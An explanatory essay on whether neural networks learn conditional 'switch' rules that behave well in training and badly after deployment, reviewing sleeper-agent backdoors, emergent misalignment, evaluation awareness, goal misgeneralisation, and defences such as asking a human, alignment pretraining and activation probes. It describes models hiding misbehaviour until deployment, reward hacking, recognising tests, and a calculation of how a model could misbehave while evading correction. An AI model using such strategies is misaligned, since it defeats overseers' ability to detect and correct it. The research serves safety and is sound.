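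Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected, in the hope that the model will behave well when the instruction is absent. This deliberately teaches a switching rule and relies on its condition being false in use. The team tried it on the Hitler data. Without any instruction, seven of the ten resulting models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without the remedy. With the training instruction present, the rate was close to 100%. In some of the models, it also rose under instructions that only shared a few words with the original, including one that told the model *not* to do what the original had asked. These models had therefore learned a condition other than the instruction's meaning.

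The remedy left a weaker switch when a model was trained on its own answers. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of general questions under the training instruction, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, at least for DeepSeek-V3.1. The team suggests that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answer ("the user wants this"), which makes training less likely to give the model a bad character. Written reasoning had the opposite effect in the largest models of *Sleeper Agents*, where the reasoning was about deception.

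All of these experiments fine-tuned models on small, artificial data sets. The closest to a realistic case is a result the team cites from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their models had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chats reduced misalignment in chats to zero, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained when the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools. Although nobody had put a cue in the data, the type of task served as one because the safety training had covered only chats.

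Training on fiction can also teach a model to switch on a cue. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving each other advice. In 100 of them, a previously helpful adviser is insulted and starts to slip harmful suggestions into friendly replies. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. GPT-4.1 trained only on stories without sabotage did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The tests used situations that were not in the stories, on topics such as medicine and home safety.

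The model had only written these stories at a user's request, so no training example showed that the rule applied to the model itself. Further experiments in *Story Imprinting* found that the model adopts habits more readily from characters who resemble it, such as helpful and polite ones. This counts against the idea that human writing supplies safe categories. A model may learn to switch its behavior most readily from a likeable character who behaves well until provoked, and such characters are common in ordinary fiction.

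### Telling a test from real use

A model can switch its behaviour at deployment only if it can recognise deployment. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They scored the judgements by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

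A score of 0.83 is well above chance but too low for a reliable switch. As with the headlines, whenever a model mistakes training for deployment, it misbehaves where engineers can correct it. It could avoid this by misbehaving only when the evidence of deployment is very strong, but then it would miss most real opportunities. The following original calculation of this trade-off assumes that the signal the model uses to tell training from deployment follows a bell curve in each setting, that the two curves have equal width, and that the model sets its threshold so that it misbehaves on one training input in 1,000.

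| AUROC | Share of deployed inputs on which the model switches |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.9% |
| 0.83 | 4% |
| 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 58% |

Even the careful model shows its divergent behavior on 1,000 of every million training inputs, which may be enough for training to correct it. But 4% of a deployed model's inputs is also a large number, and models are getting better at recognizing evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability rises with model size along a power law, in models that include the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

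Some models recognise tests without being asked. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that Claude 3 Opus remarked that it was being tested during an information-retrieval exercise, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the purpose of an alignment test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

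A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and tried it on real conversations and on questions from an honesty test. At each model's best layer, the probe separated the real conversations from the test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions gave no hint that it had noticed the test, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention one.

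Test questions differ from real conversations in topic and style, so the probe may partly be detecting the kind of text instead of a concept of testing. This may not matter for a switching hypothesis, because a network with no concept of testing could still change its behavior in response to the prompt's style.

The team had copies of two models from successive stages of training, and in both the separation was present before any fine-tuning. A detector for C can therefore form from pretraining alone. There was little sign of R′, however. A second model graded the answers for awareness of testing, and it gave its top grade, for adapting strategically to the test, to at most 0.2% of any of the six models' answers. When the researchers strengthened the "evaluation" signal inside four of the models, the average grade rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the signal can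 affect what a model writes, although it rarely did so without this intervention.

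## Which solution networks find when the data allow several

A network's inductive bias could lead it to G instead of R even when nobody plants a switch or supplies a cue. Researchers have measured this bias in untrained networks by checking which functions they compute, and in trained networks by giving them data that fit several rules.

### Random networks compute simple functions

A network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1, has 128 possible input combinations. A table of 128 bits therefore describes everything the network does, and there are 2^128 such tables. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, set the weights of such a network at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each table came up. The tables that came up again and again were simple ones. If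 every table were equally likely, we would not expect to see any of them twice. By extrapolating, they estimated that the most probable table is about 10^39 times as likely as the least probable.

They relate this to a general bound on maps from parameters to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is an approximate description length for the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound is an upper limit, so complex functions are rare, but some simple functions may be rare too.

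K̃ only approximates K. The team mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the pieces a simple compressor needs when it reads the table from one end and copies any stretch that has already appeared. This detects repetition but misses other kinds of order. The first million binary digits of π have a small K, because a short program computes them, but their Lempel-Ziv complexity is about as high as that of random digits. Other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the table, also correlated with probability, though they differed in which regularities they captured. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the bias favours all short programs.

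By our calculation, the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the grue function for emeralds is 7 bits higher than that of the intended function. Both functions are the ones from earlier, with e as the first input and a last input t that is 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards. The compressor splits the intended table into three pieces and the grue table into four, and each piece counts for log₂ 128 = 7 bits. If each bit halves a function's probability, the odds against the switch are 128 to 1. This result is for an untrained network that receives the switch condition as a single clean input. Its prior would favour the intended function, but by far less than the billions to one that the universal prior gave against flooding from one particular day.

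### Simpler than the target

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether the bias explains what networks learn. They used the same seven-input system and a type of network whose bias weakens when its initial weights are larger. They trained each network to fit 64 entries of a target table and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 tables fit the training entries. Strongly biased networks did much better than weakly biased ones on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

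A weak bias toward simple tables is not enough to make networks produce mostly simple tables, because complex tables are so numerous. The number of tables with complexity K grows as 2^K. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of each table falls as about 2^(−K), so each level of complexity gets roughly the same total probability. In the most weakly biased networks, the simplest tables were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average table, but the networks mostly produced complex ones.

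The function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. A household robot with this bias might learn to clean but miss a real exception, such as the law that bans a bleach starting in 2030.

These results don't show that the bias would exclude a switch, because the training entries were a random sample of the whole table. Mingard and colleagues approximate the chance that a function fits m random examples as (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the share of the table it gets wrong. The grue function above is wrong on half the table, so it has about a 1 in 2 × 10^19 chance of fitting 64 random examples. If all 64 examples come from before the switch, it is certain to fit them, and only the prior odds of about 128 to 1 are against it. Good results on a random test set may therefore come more from the examples than from the prior.

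A preference for simplicity does not necessarily help a network generalise, either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) breaks a common explanation of why large networks generalise into three steps. Training has an implicit bias, the bias is towards simplicity, and simplicity is good for generalisation. The last step can fail even if the first two hold. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) studies transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. It finds that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method, has a weaker simplicity bias than ordinary gradient descent, and identifies this as a key reason why the method generalises better.

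### Agents that ran past the coin

The CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin had learned a simpler rule than the intended one. In training, the coin was always next to a wall, so "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "keep moving right" earned the same reward. To find out which rule the agents were following, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) built an end wall that agents could pass through. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached this wall, which suggests it had learned "keep moving right".

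An agent that ignores the coin can still bump into it. *CoinRun* (2023) trained such an agent again and put the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Training also produced a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. So the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the policy had learned to move in one direction, even though both were trained on the same rewards. Inspecting a critic's estimates may therefore mislead researchers about what the policy will do.

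Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it generalised by colour rather than shape, although both fit the training data equally well. They expect the objectives that agents learn by mistake to be easier to learn than the intended one, either because they use simpler features or because they give more frequent feedback.

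More varied training helped, but the amount of variation needed differed. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to go after coins anywhere. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, an agent trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It still used location as a guide when the cheese's position began to vary in training, and stopped only when the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

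A Bayesian learner that was certain about how rewards work would reject "go to the corner" the first time the cheese was elsewhere, but a network can keep a slightly wrong rule that still earns most of the reward.

### Two rules that agree on half the cases

In CoinRun, running right is plainly easier than finding a coin. In 2025, researchers compared two solutions that were closer in difficulty. Each was an operation that combines two items into a third. The items were the 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and the first operation combined two rearrangements into the single one that has the same effect as doing them in sequence. The second operation gave the same answer as the first for 55% of the pairs. The researchers trained 100 small networks on exactly those pairs and examined their answers for the rest.

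The two operations are related much like green and grue. They always agree if the first rearrangement takes an even number of swaps, and usually disagree if it takes an odd number. Each can therefore be described as the other with a different rule for the odd case, and neither is more plausible as the intended operation.

About 90 of the networks learned neither operation in full. About 4 learned to combine rearrangements in the ordinary way and about 6 learned the rival operation, too few to show a preference. With four cards instead of five, and 10,000 networks, 93% learned neither, 6.5% learned the ordinary operation and 0.5% learned its rival, a preference of 13 to 1, or under 4 bits. In another pair of operations, the networks only ever learned the one that gave the same answer whichever item came first, as addition does. In a fourth pair they learned neither.

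The 90 networks did more than memorise their training pairs, although the researchers describe them as having memorised. When the researchers held back 40% of the pairs on which the two operations agree, the networks always got those right too. A network could therefore generalise correctly where the two rules agree and still follow neither rule elsewhere. The unsuccessful networks' answers elsewhere varied and generally weren't a simple mixture of the two operations. This is closer to an irregular hypothesis than to either R or a tidy G.

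Simplicity partly predicted which operation a network learned. Networks that learned the favoured four-card operation tended to have smaller weights, lower training error and a lower local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is low when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. But many networks that learned neither operation also had low coefficients, and the measures were too closely related for the researchers to tell which one mattered. They found no measure of the operations themselves that always predicted which one a network would learn.

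Further training on ambiguous data could also change what a network had already learned. The researchers first taught networks the ordinary five-card operation, then trained them further only on pairs where both operations agree. About 7% of these networks partly lost the operation while still answering every training pair correctly, as did 8% of those first taught the rival operation. The same pairs would not have changed a Bayesian learner's odds between the two operations. So ordinary training could weaken a switch that it never tests, but also the intended rule.

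### Bad medical advice and general misbehaviour

Language models start with far more knowledge than these small networks. If engineers fine-tune one on bad medical advice alone, the data fit both a narrow rule, "give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise", and a general one, "give bad answers". The narrow rule has a switch that depends on the topic. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

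Later work found the same pattern with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data with 168 prompts from outside those fields. The medical models misbehaved in 26.8% of their answers, the financial models in 34.5% and the sports models in 27.3%.

The network can represent the narrow rule. Turner and colleagues trained a model to follow it by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training, it reverted to general misbehaviour.

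The team compared the two solutions in two further ways. They called a solution efficient if it fitted the training data well with only a small change to the model. The general solution achieved a lower training error, usually with a smaller change. To test stability, they replaced the learned change x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If ε is 0.6, for example, 80% of the learned change remains. At every level of noise, the narrow solution's training error rose more than the general solution's.

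Surprisingly, the general solution fits even the medical examples better than the narrow one does. One team member suggested that the narrow solution sometimes fails to recognise a medical question, and that such failures add a lot to the usual training error. The error on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.5, so its average error is 0.69. If the narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95% of the questions but 0.001 on the 5% it fails to recognise, its average error is 0.83, although its average probability is higher. This explanation remains a guess, and a critic replied that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so it isn't clear why they would fail.

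Adding examples of good conduct did not easily produce the narrow rule either. When bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data and the rest was good advice on other subjects, the model still became generally misaligned. It stopped misbehaving on general questions only when the team diluted the bad advice 1 to 12, and by then it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat misbehaved mainly when a cue was present. Counterexamples to a general rule can therefore produce a switching rule, but don't always.

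Whether the favoured solution is the broader one depends on how we divide up behaviour. Soligo says that the team's domains are semantic categories, so going from a wrong recommendation about vitamins to misconduct outside medicine counts as moving between domains. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* proposes distinguishing several levels of generalisation instead. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful, so that instruction might be easier for a model to learn than a rule about medicine. If "harmful adviser" is a single category for the network, the narrow medical rule is the one with an arbitrary boundary, as grue is for us, although it would have done less harm.

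### Simplicity learned from examples

Language models also infer rules from their prompts without any change to their weights. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studied this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the chances for the next symbol depend only on a fixed number of preceding symbols, called the chain's order. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference, so a sequence from it fits both kinds of rule.

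Transformers trained on both simple and complex chains favoured the simpler rule when a sequence fitted both. Those trained only on order-3 chains used order-3 statistics even for order-1 sequences. The preference for simplicity therefore came at least partly from the training examples. By the same reasoning, a model trained mostly on rules that stay the same may be more likely to predict that a new rule will stay the same than a model trained on many temporary rules.

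The solution a network finds also depends on how varied the data are. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes work by Kawata and colleagues on transformers that could solve a task either by looking for matching content or by relying on position in the sequence, a shortcut that fails outside the training distribution. As the diversity of the training data increased, the favoured solution changed sharply from the shortcut to matching content. Position is a simple kind of clock, so this is some evidence that varied data discourage rules tied to time, at least if the variety makes the clock a poor predictor.

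### Stored switches and constant goals

The narrow medical model is the closest of these cases to G. It behaves in two ways and needs some test to choose between them, and further training removes this split once nothing protects it. This counts against the idea that networks store arbitrary boundaries. However, the general solution fit the data better than the narrow one, so training could improve the fit by moving to it. Moving from G to R would not improve the fit if the network never mistakes G's switch condition for true during training, so the result is only weak evidence against a G that switches on an exact password or date.

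It is hardly evidence against F, the constant goal of flooding rooms, because F has no stored boundary for training to remove. A commenter on the work by Turner and colleagues made the related point, from experience, that changing a model's personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary rule such as "answer well only if the prompt contains this password". But some personalities produce conditional behavior. For example, a model whose personality is to do whatever training rewards might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones.

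The CoinRun agents and the small networks that learned group operations had no knowledge of their own training, so none could have been deceptively aligned, whatever their bias. A language model may have that knowledge, but the fine-tuning experiments measured how often models gave bad answers, not whether they reasoned about being retrained.

It isn't clear how far results from small networks apply to large ones. Mingard and colleagues found that calculations for infinitely wide networks closely matched results from their small ones, which suggests that size matters little for whether networks generalise at all. But they think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from further biases that the training method adds. In *Sleeper Agents*, safety training removed the planted switch from the smallest models but not from the largest. If small networks avoid conditional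 rules partly because they have limited capacity, larger networks will be more likely to learn them.

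## What could tell the hypotheses apart before the switch

A large network's inductive bias may not stop it from learning a switch, and more data of the same kind does not change the odds between R and G. Engineers can still try to make the switch condition C true during training, or have the system ask a person when C becomes true in use. They can also try to improve the starting odds, or look for the switch inside the network.

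### Changing the date in training

Engineers could set the household robot's clock to a random date between 2020 and 2059 at the start of each training episode, and reward cleaning whatever the date. A robot that floods rooms from 2030 onwards would then do so in about three quarters of the episodes, where training can correct it. The chance that ten episodes in a row are all set before 2030 is about one in a million. Flooding that happens on fewer dates is harder to detect. If the robot floods rooms only on 1 January 2030, there is about an even chance that 10,000 episodes never include that date.

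*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers how far good behaviour in training can be trusted if a system can't tell training from deployment. Assume that the system has the same unknown chance of misbehaving at every step, and that all values of this chance are equally likely at first. If it gets through m training steps without misbehaving, the probability that it misbehaves at least once in n steps of deployment is

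n/(m + n + 1).

After a million good steps, this probability is 0.1% for the next thousand steps but 50% for the next million. With n = 1, the formula gives Laplace's estimate for the sunrise.

The formula doesn't apply if the system can tell the two settings apart. According to the post, this will probably be very hard to prevent, because any detectable difference is enough, not just the clock. A false date in the prompt hardly ever changes the year that a language model's verbs imply, so it would probably fail to trigger a switch tied to that year. If the network can tell a staged 2030 from the real one, "clean unless it is really 2030" fits the new training data perfectly. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* similarly left the models with a more exact trigger.

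Engineers also need to know the right reward for each date. If they reward the robot for using bleach whatever the date, it will learn to ignore the law that bans bleach from 2030 onward.

### Conditions that nobody can stage

Engineers can't stage some conditions in a test. In the standard example, which the post credits to Paul Christiano, a system misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. This number, from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two large primes, and nobody had factored it when the post appeared. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easy, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 takes a search, which becomes vastly longer for a number the size of RSA-2048. Even engineers who knew exactly what triggered the misbehavior couldn't produce an input to test it. Once somebody published the factors, a deployed system could receive them in its input.

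The example is contrived, but the same difficulty arises with any C that is easier to check than to bring about. Nobody can forge the factors of RSA-2048, because multiplying them would expose a fake, whereas a forged headline can stand in for many other events if the network treats it as real.

Christiano's proposed remedy is to describe the input instead of producing it. One such description is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". In the post's version, an overseer estimates

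P(an input fits the description) × P(the system misbehaves, if the input fits),

and training penalises the system accordingly. The first factor keeps far-fetched descriptions from counting for much. The second is the difficult one, because the overseer can't run the system on an input that nobody has. The estimate has to come from examining how the network works, so this remedy is only as good as the tools for doing that.

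A commenter on the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* suggested training systems entirely in artificial worlds drawn at random from a broad distribution. If the real world were another draw from that distribution, a system could not tell when deployment had begun. Running it in n artificial worlds, each for as long as its eventual deployment, would reduce the probability of failure to roughly 1/n. Hubinger replied that any competitive system will read text from the internet, and will learn from it what year it is and whether anyone has factored RSA-2048. The two agreed that the weak point was the assumption that the real world comes from the training distribution.

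### Asking a person when the hypotheses disagree

Engineers can also let the system keep learning after deployment. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, call a setting low-stakes if no single action would be catastrophic. In such a setting, a robot that floods one room in 2030 can learn from the correction. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes a similar point about debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Continued training can keep the error rate below a fixed limit, which might be enough if a few mistakes are acceptable.

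If even one mistake is too many, the system has to ask before it acts. The forum post presented a learner that does this, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes it in full. The learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and it starts with a prior over models of that person. Here R and G become predictions about what the person will do.

At each step, the learner ranks its models by posterior probability. A model belongs to the top set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the learner uses the remainder to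 ask:

P(ask) = 1 − Σₐ min π(a), with the minimum taken over the models π in the top set.

If it asks, the person chooses the action, and the learner updates its probabilities on that choice. It doesn't update on its own actions.

Suppose the robot starts work in December 2029 with three models of its owner. In the first, the owner always cleans. In the second, the owner cleans until 1 January 2030 and then floods. In the third, the owner tosses a coin each time to decide between cleaning and flooding. The real owner always cleans. The priors are invented, and α is 0.01.

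| Model of the owner | At the start | After five answers in December | After one answer on 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cleans | 0.80 | 0.947 | 0.997 |
| Cleans, then floods from 2030 | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.16 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Chance that the robot asks next | 0.5 | 0 in December, 1 on 1 January | 0 |

At first, the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to cleaning is 0.5, from the coin-tossing model, and the lowest for flooding is 0. So the robot cleans without asking half the time and asks the other half. After five answers, the coin-tossing model drops out of the top set, and the robot stops asking. On 1 January, one remaining model assigns probability 1 to the owner cleaning, and the other assigns probability 1 to the owner flooding. The lowest probability for each action is now 0, so the robot is certain to ask, and the answer eliminates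 the switching model before the robot has flooded anything.

The method doesn't depend on R being the most probable model. If we swap the priors of the first two models, the robot still asks on 1 January, because the right model, with a probability of 0.047, is still in the top set. If α were 0.1, the right model would be outside the set, and the robot would flood the room without asking.

Having the robot ask also works for any switch condition, including one that depends on the factors of RSA-2048, because the robot asks when the condition comes true and nobody has to stage it. A model that cleans until inspections end and then floods, like the robot with the constant goal F, is treated the same way as G, because the method depends only on whether a model predicts a different action from the right model's.

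### The bound on questions

Let w be the prior probability of the true model and N the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that

E[Σₜ P(ask at step t)³] ≤ N(24/w + 12)/α³.

Because this bounds the sum of the cubes, the learner may keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, if the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

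The learner was tested on a toy problem in which an assistant recommends restaurants to three travellers, who quit if the recommendations clearly depart from their tastes. The learner had about half a million models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions, and no traveller quit. About 12,300 steps in each run called for a recommendation, so a person had to supply only about 4% of them. If all the models had equal priors, the theorem's limit on the sum of the cubes would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this problem, which is far too loose to help anyone plan for the number of questions.

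Both results assume that the true model is among those the learner considers, an assumption the paper describes as unrealistic in many settings. Designers also have to set α well below w without knowing w, and the paper gives no general method for estimating w.

### Objections to asking

Christiano objected that the number of questions could be enormous. Suppose there are 10,957 switching models, one for each day of the next thirty years, and each is as probable as the right model. Every morning one of them predicts a flood, so the robot asks every day for thirty years. It can't safely go with the majority, because most of the models may predict a flood on the same day. In such cases the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thinks w is probably below 2^(−10^14) for a realistic model of a person.

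Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it far-fetched. Most wrong models make mistakes about ordinary things, so early answers should eliminate a large share of them. After that, the number of questions should depend on how probable the treacherous models are relative to the right one.

Christiano was not reassured, because if the right model takes a trillion bits to describe, he wouldn't be surprised if it needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous model. Short programs can be padded with useless bits, so there would then be about 2^100 treacherous models no longer than the right one. In the worst case that means about 10^30 questions. Cohen expected the treacherous model to be longer, because it has to compute both what the person would do and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, as when a short program generates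 a long one and runs it. This is much the same dispute as the one over whether F has a shorter description than R.

Another commenter proposed a simpler rule for the case where a person chooses between two actions and never acts at random. The rule uses ε, an upper limit on the total prior probability of harmful models, and δ, a lower limit on the prior probability of the true model. The learner discards every model with a prior below δ. If the remaining models all agree, or if those favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than ε, the learner acts without asking. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 0.04 and δ is 0.0001, the second term is 400.

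Christiano accepted that this settles the question for that simple case, but he still thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more. He also pointed out that efficient systems mostly run one model at a time, so running all the others could multiply the computation needed to use the system by ε/δ.

Hubinger objected that ordinary training produces a single network, with no others to compare it with. Engineers could train several networks from different random starting points and have the robot ask when they disagree, but he expects networks from the same training process to make highly correlated mistakes. The experiments in the previous section give mixed evidence on whether disagreement would reveal a problem. The small networks that learned group operations often gave different answers on pairs outside their training data, so disagreement would have been a useful warning.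 In the example with colour and shape, however, the trained network always sorts by colour, so even a hundred networks trained this way would all give the same wrong answer.

### Changing the starting odds

If later data preserve the odds between R and G, an early change in those odds should last. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether text about AI in a language model's original training data affects its later behavior. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more models, the team added synthetic news articles, textbook chapters, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the data. AI systems behaved badly under pressure in the documents added for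 one model, and behaved well in those added for the other.

The team then asked each model to act as an AI assistant and choose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team held back the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

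| Training text | Questions that the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. The benefit carried over to the held-back questions and lasted through later training on example conversations and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

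We can express these results in bits, although they measure choices and not the probabilities of hypotheses. On the covered questions, reducing misaligned choices from 45% to 9% multiplies the odds of an aligned choice by about 8, or 3 bits. After the later training, the difference between the two models is about 2.4 bits. These are large effects on behaviour, but small compared with the penalty of 10 or 15 bits for a switch in some of the earlier examples.

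After the later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit the idea of a preserved prior. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment. The models were small, the team trained only one of each kind, and choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a long task.

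None of the questions tested a switch, and critics argue that using stories about helpful AIs runs into Goodman's problem again. Such a story fits "this AI is helpful" and "this AI is helpful until it is sure that nobody is testing it" equally well, so more of them won't change the odds between the two. Defenders reply that in fiction a hidden danger usually comes out before the end, so a story that ends without a betrayal is some evidence that none was coming. They propose stories set long after deployment, in which an AI has had many chances to turn on people and never has.

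Such stories could describe conditions that engineers can't stage. A writer can say that someone factored RSA-2048 in 2041 and the robot went on cleaning, without knowing the factors. It would take an experiment to find out whether a network would apply the lesson when it saw the real factors. The choice of character also matters, because the model that learned the benevolent goals of the machine in *Terminator 2* also learned the hostile ones from the first film.

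### Looking inside the network

A network that has learned G must contain something that computes whether C is true and something that produces the behaviour R′ rewards. In principle, engineers could find these before C comes true. The probes for future headlines and for test questions have detected signals that a model could use to compute C. But a harmless model also needs to represent what has happened and what kind of text it is processing, so finding such a signal doesn't show that the model has a switch.

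John Burden's script for a video about the experiment describes how Anthropic's researchers examined the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They gave a model two short imaginary conversations, one in which it answered a simple question truthfully and one in which it lied. For each conversation, they recorded the network's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers, and they took the difference as a direction. Activations from prompts that set off the planted behaviour lay towards one end of this direction, and those from ordinary prompts lay towards the other. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour to find the direction. The choice of question hardly mattered, and asking whether Beijing is the capital of China worked well.

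Engineers can use this method to check whether a particular prompt will set off the behaviour. If no prompt makes C true, the detector has nothing to find, so a lack of detections before 2030 would not rule out G. The detector could still be useful as an alarm, because it might respond when the real factors of RSA-2048 appeared and make the robot ask its owner before acting. False alarms could be a problem. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger and the detector wrongly responds to 1% of the others, it would give about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

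Burden also warns that the clear separation could be a by-product of how the researchers planted the switches. A model that acquired a switch in some other way might not show this separation.

Engineers can also alter a signal inside the network instead of the input, as Heidari and colleagues did when they strengthened the "evaluation" signal. If engineers found the signal that represents "someone has factored RSA-2048", they could turn it on without having the factors and see whether the robot floods the room. The test depends on finding the right signal, and an artificial change could also produce behaviour that the real event never would.

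With the constant goal F, there is no separate switch to find. An honest robot needs similar knowledge and planning, so the difference lies in the goal itself. Researchers disagree about whether networks represent goals separately, and a part that seems to represent the goal can mislead, as the CoinRun agent's critic did.

F could be easier to detect than G because its reasoning should affect the robot's behaviour during training. A robot with F cleans because it expects retraining if it doesn't, whereas G's second rule can go unused until 2030. The detector that Burden describes separated prompts that led to bad behaviour from prompts that led to good behaviour. It did not test for F's reasoning, so it could classify a robot that was cleaning only to avoid retraining as normal. To catch F in training, a detector would have to distinguish between two robots that both clean the room but for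 different reasons.
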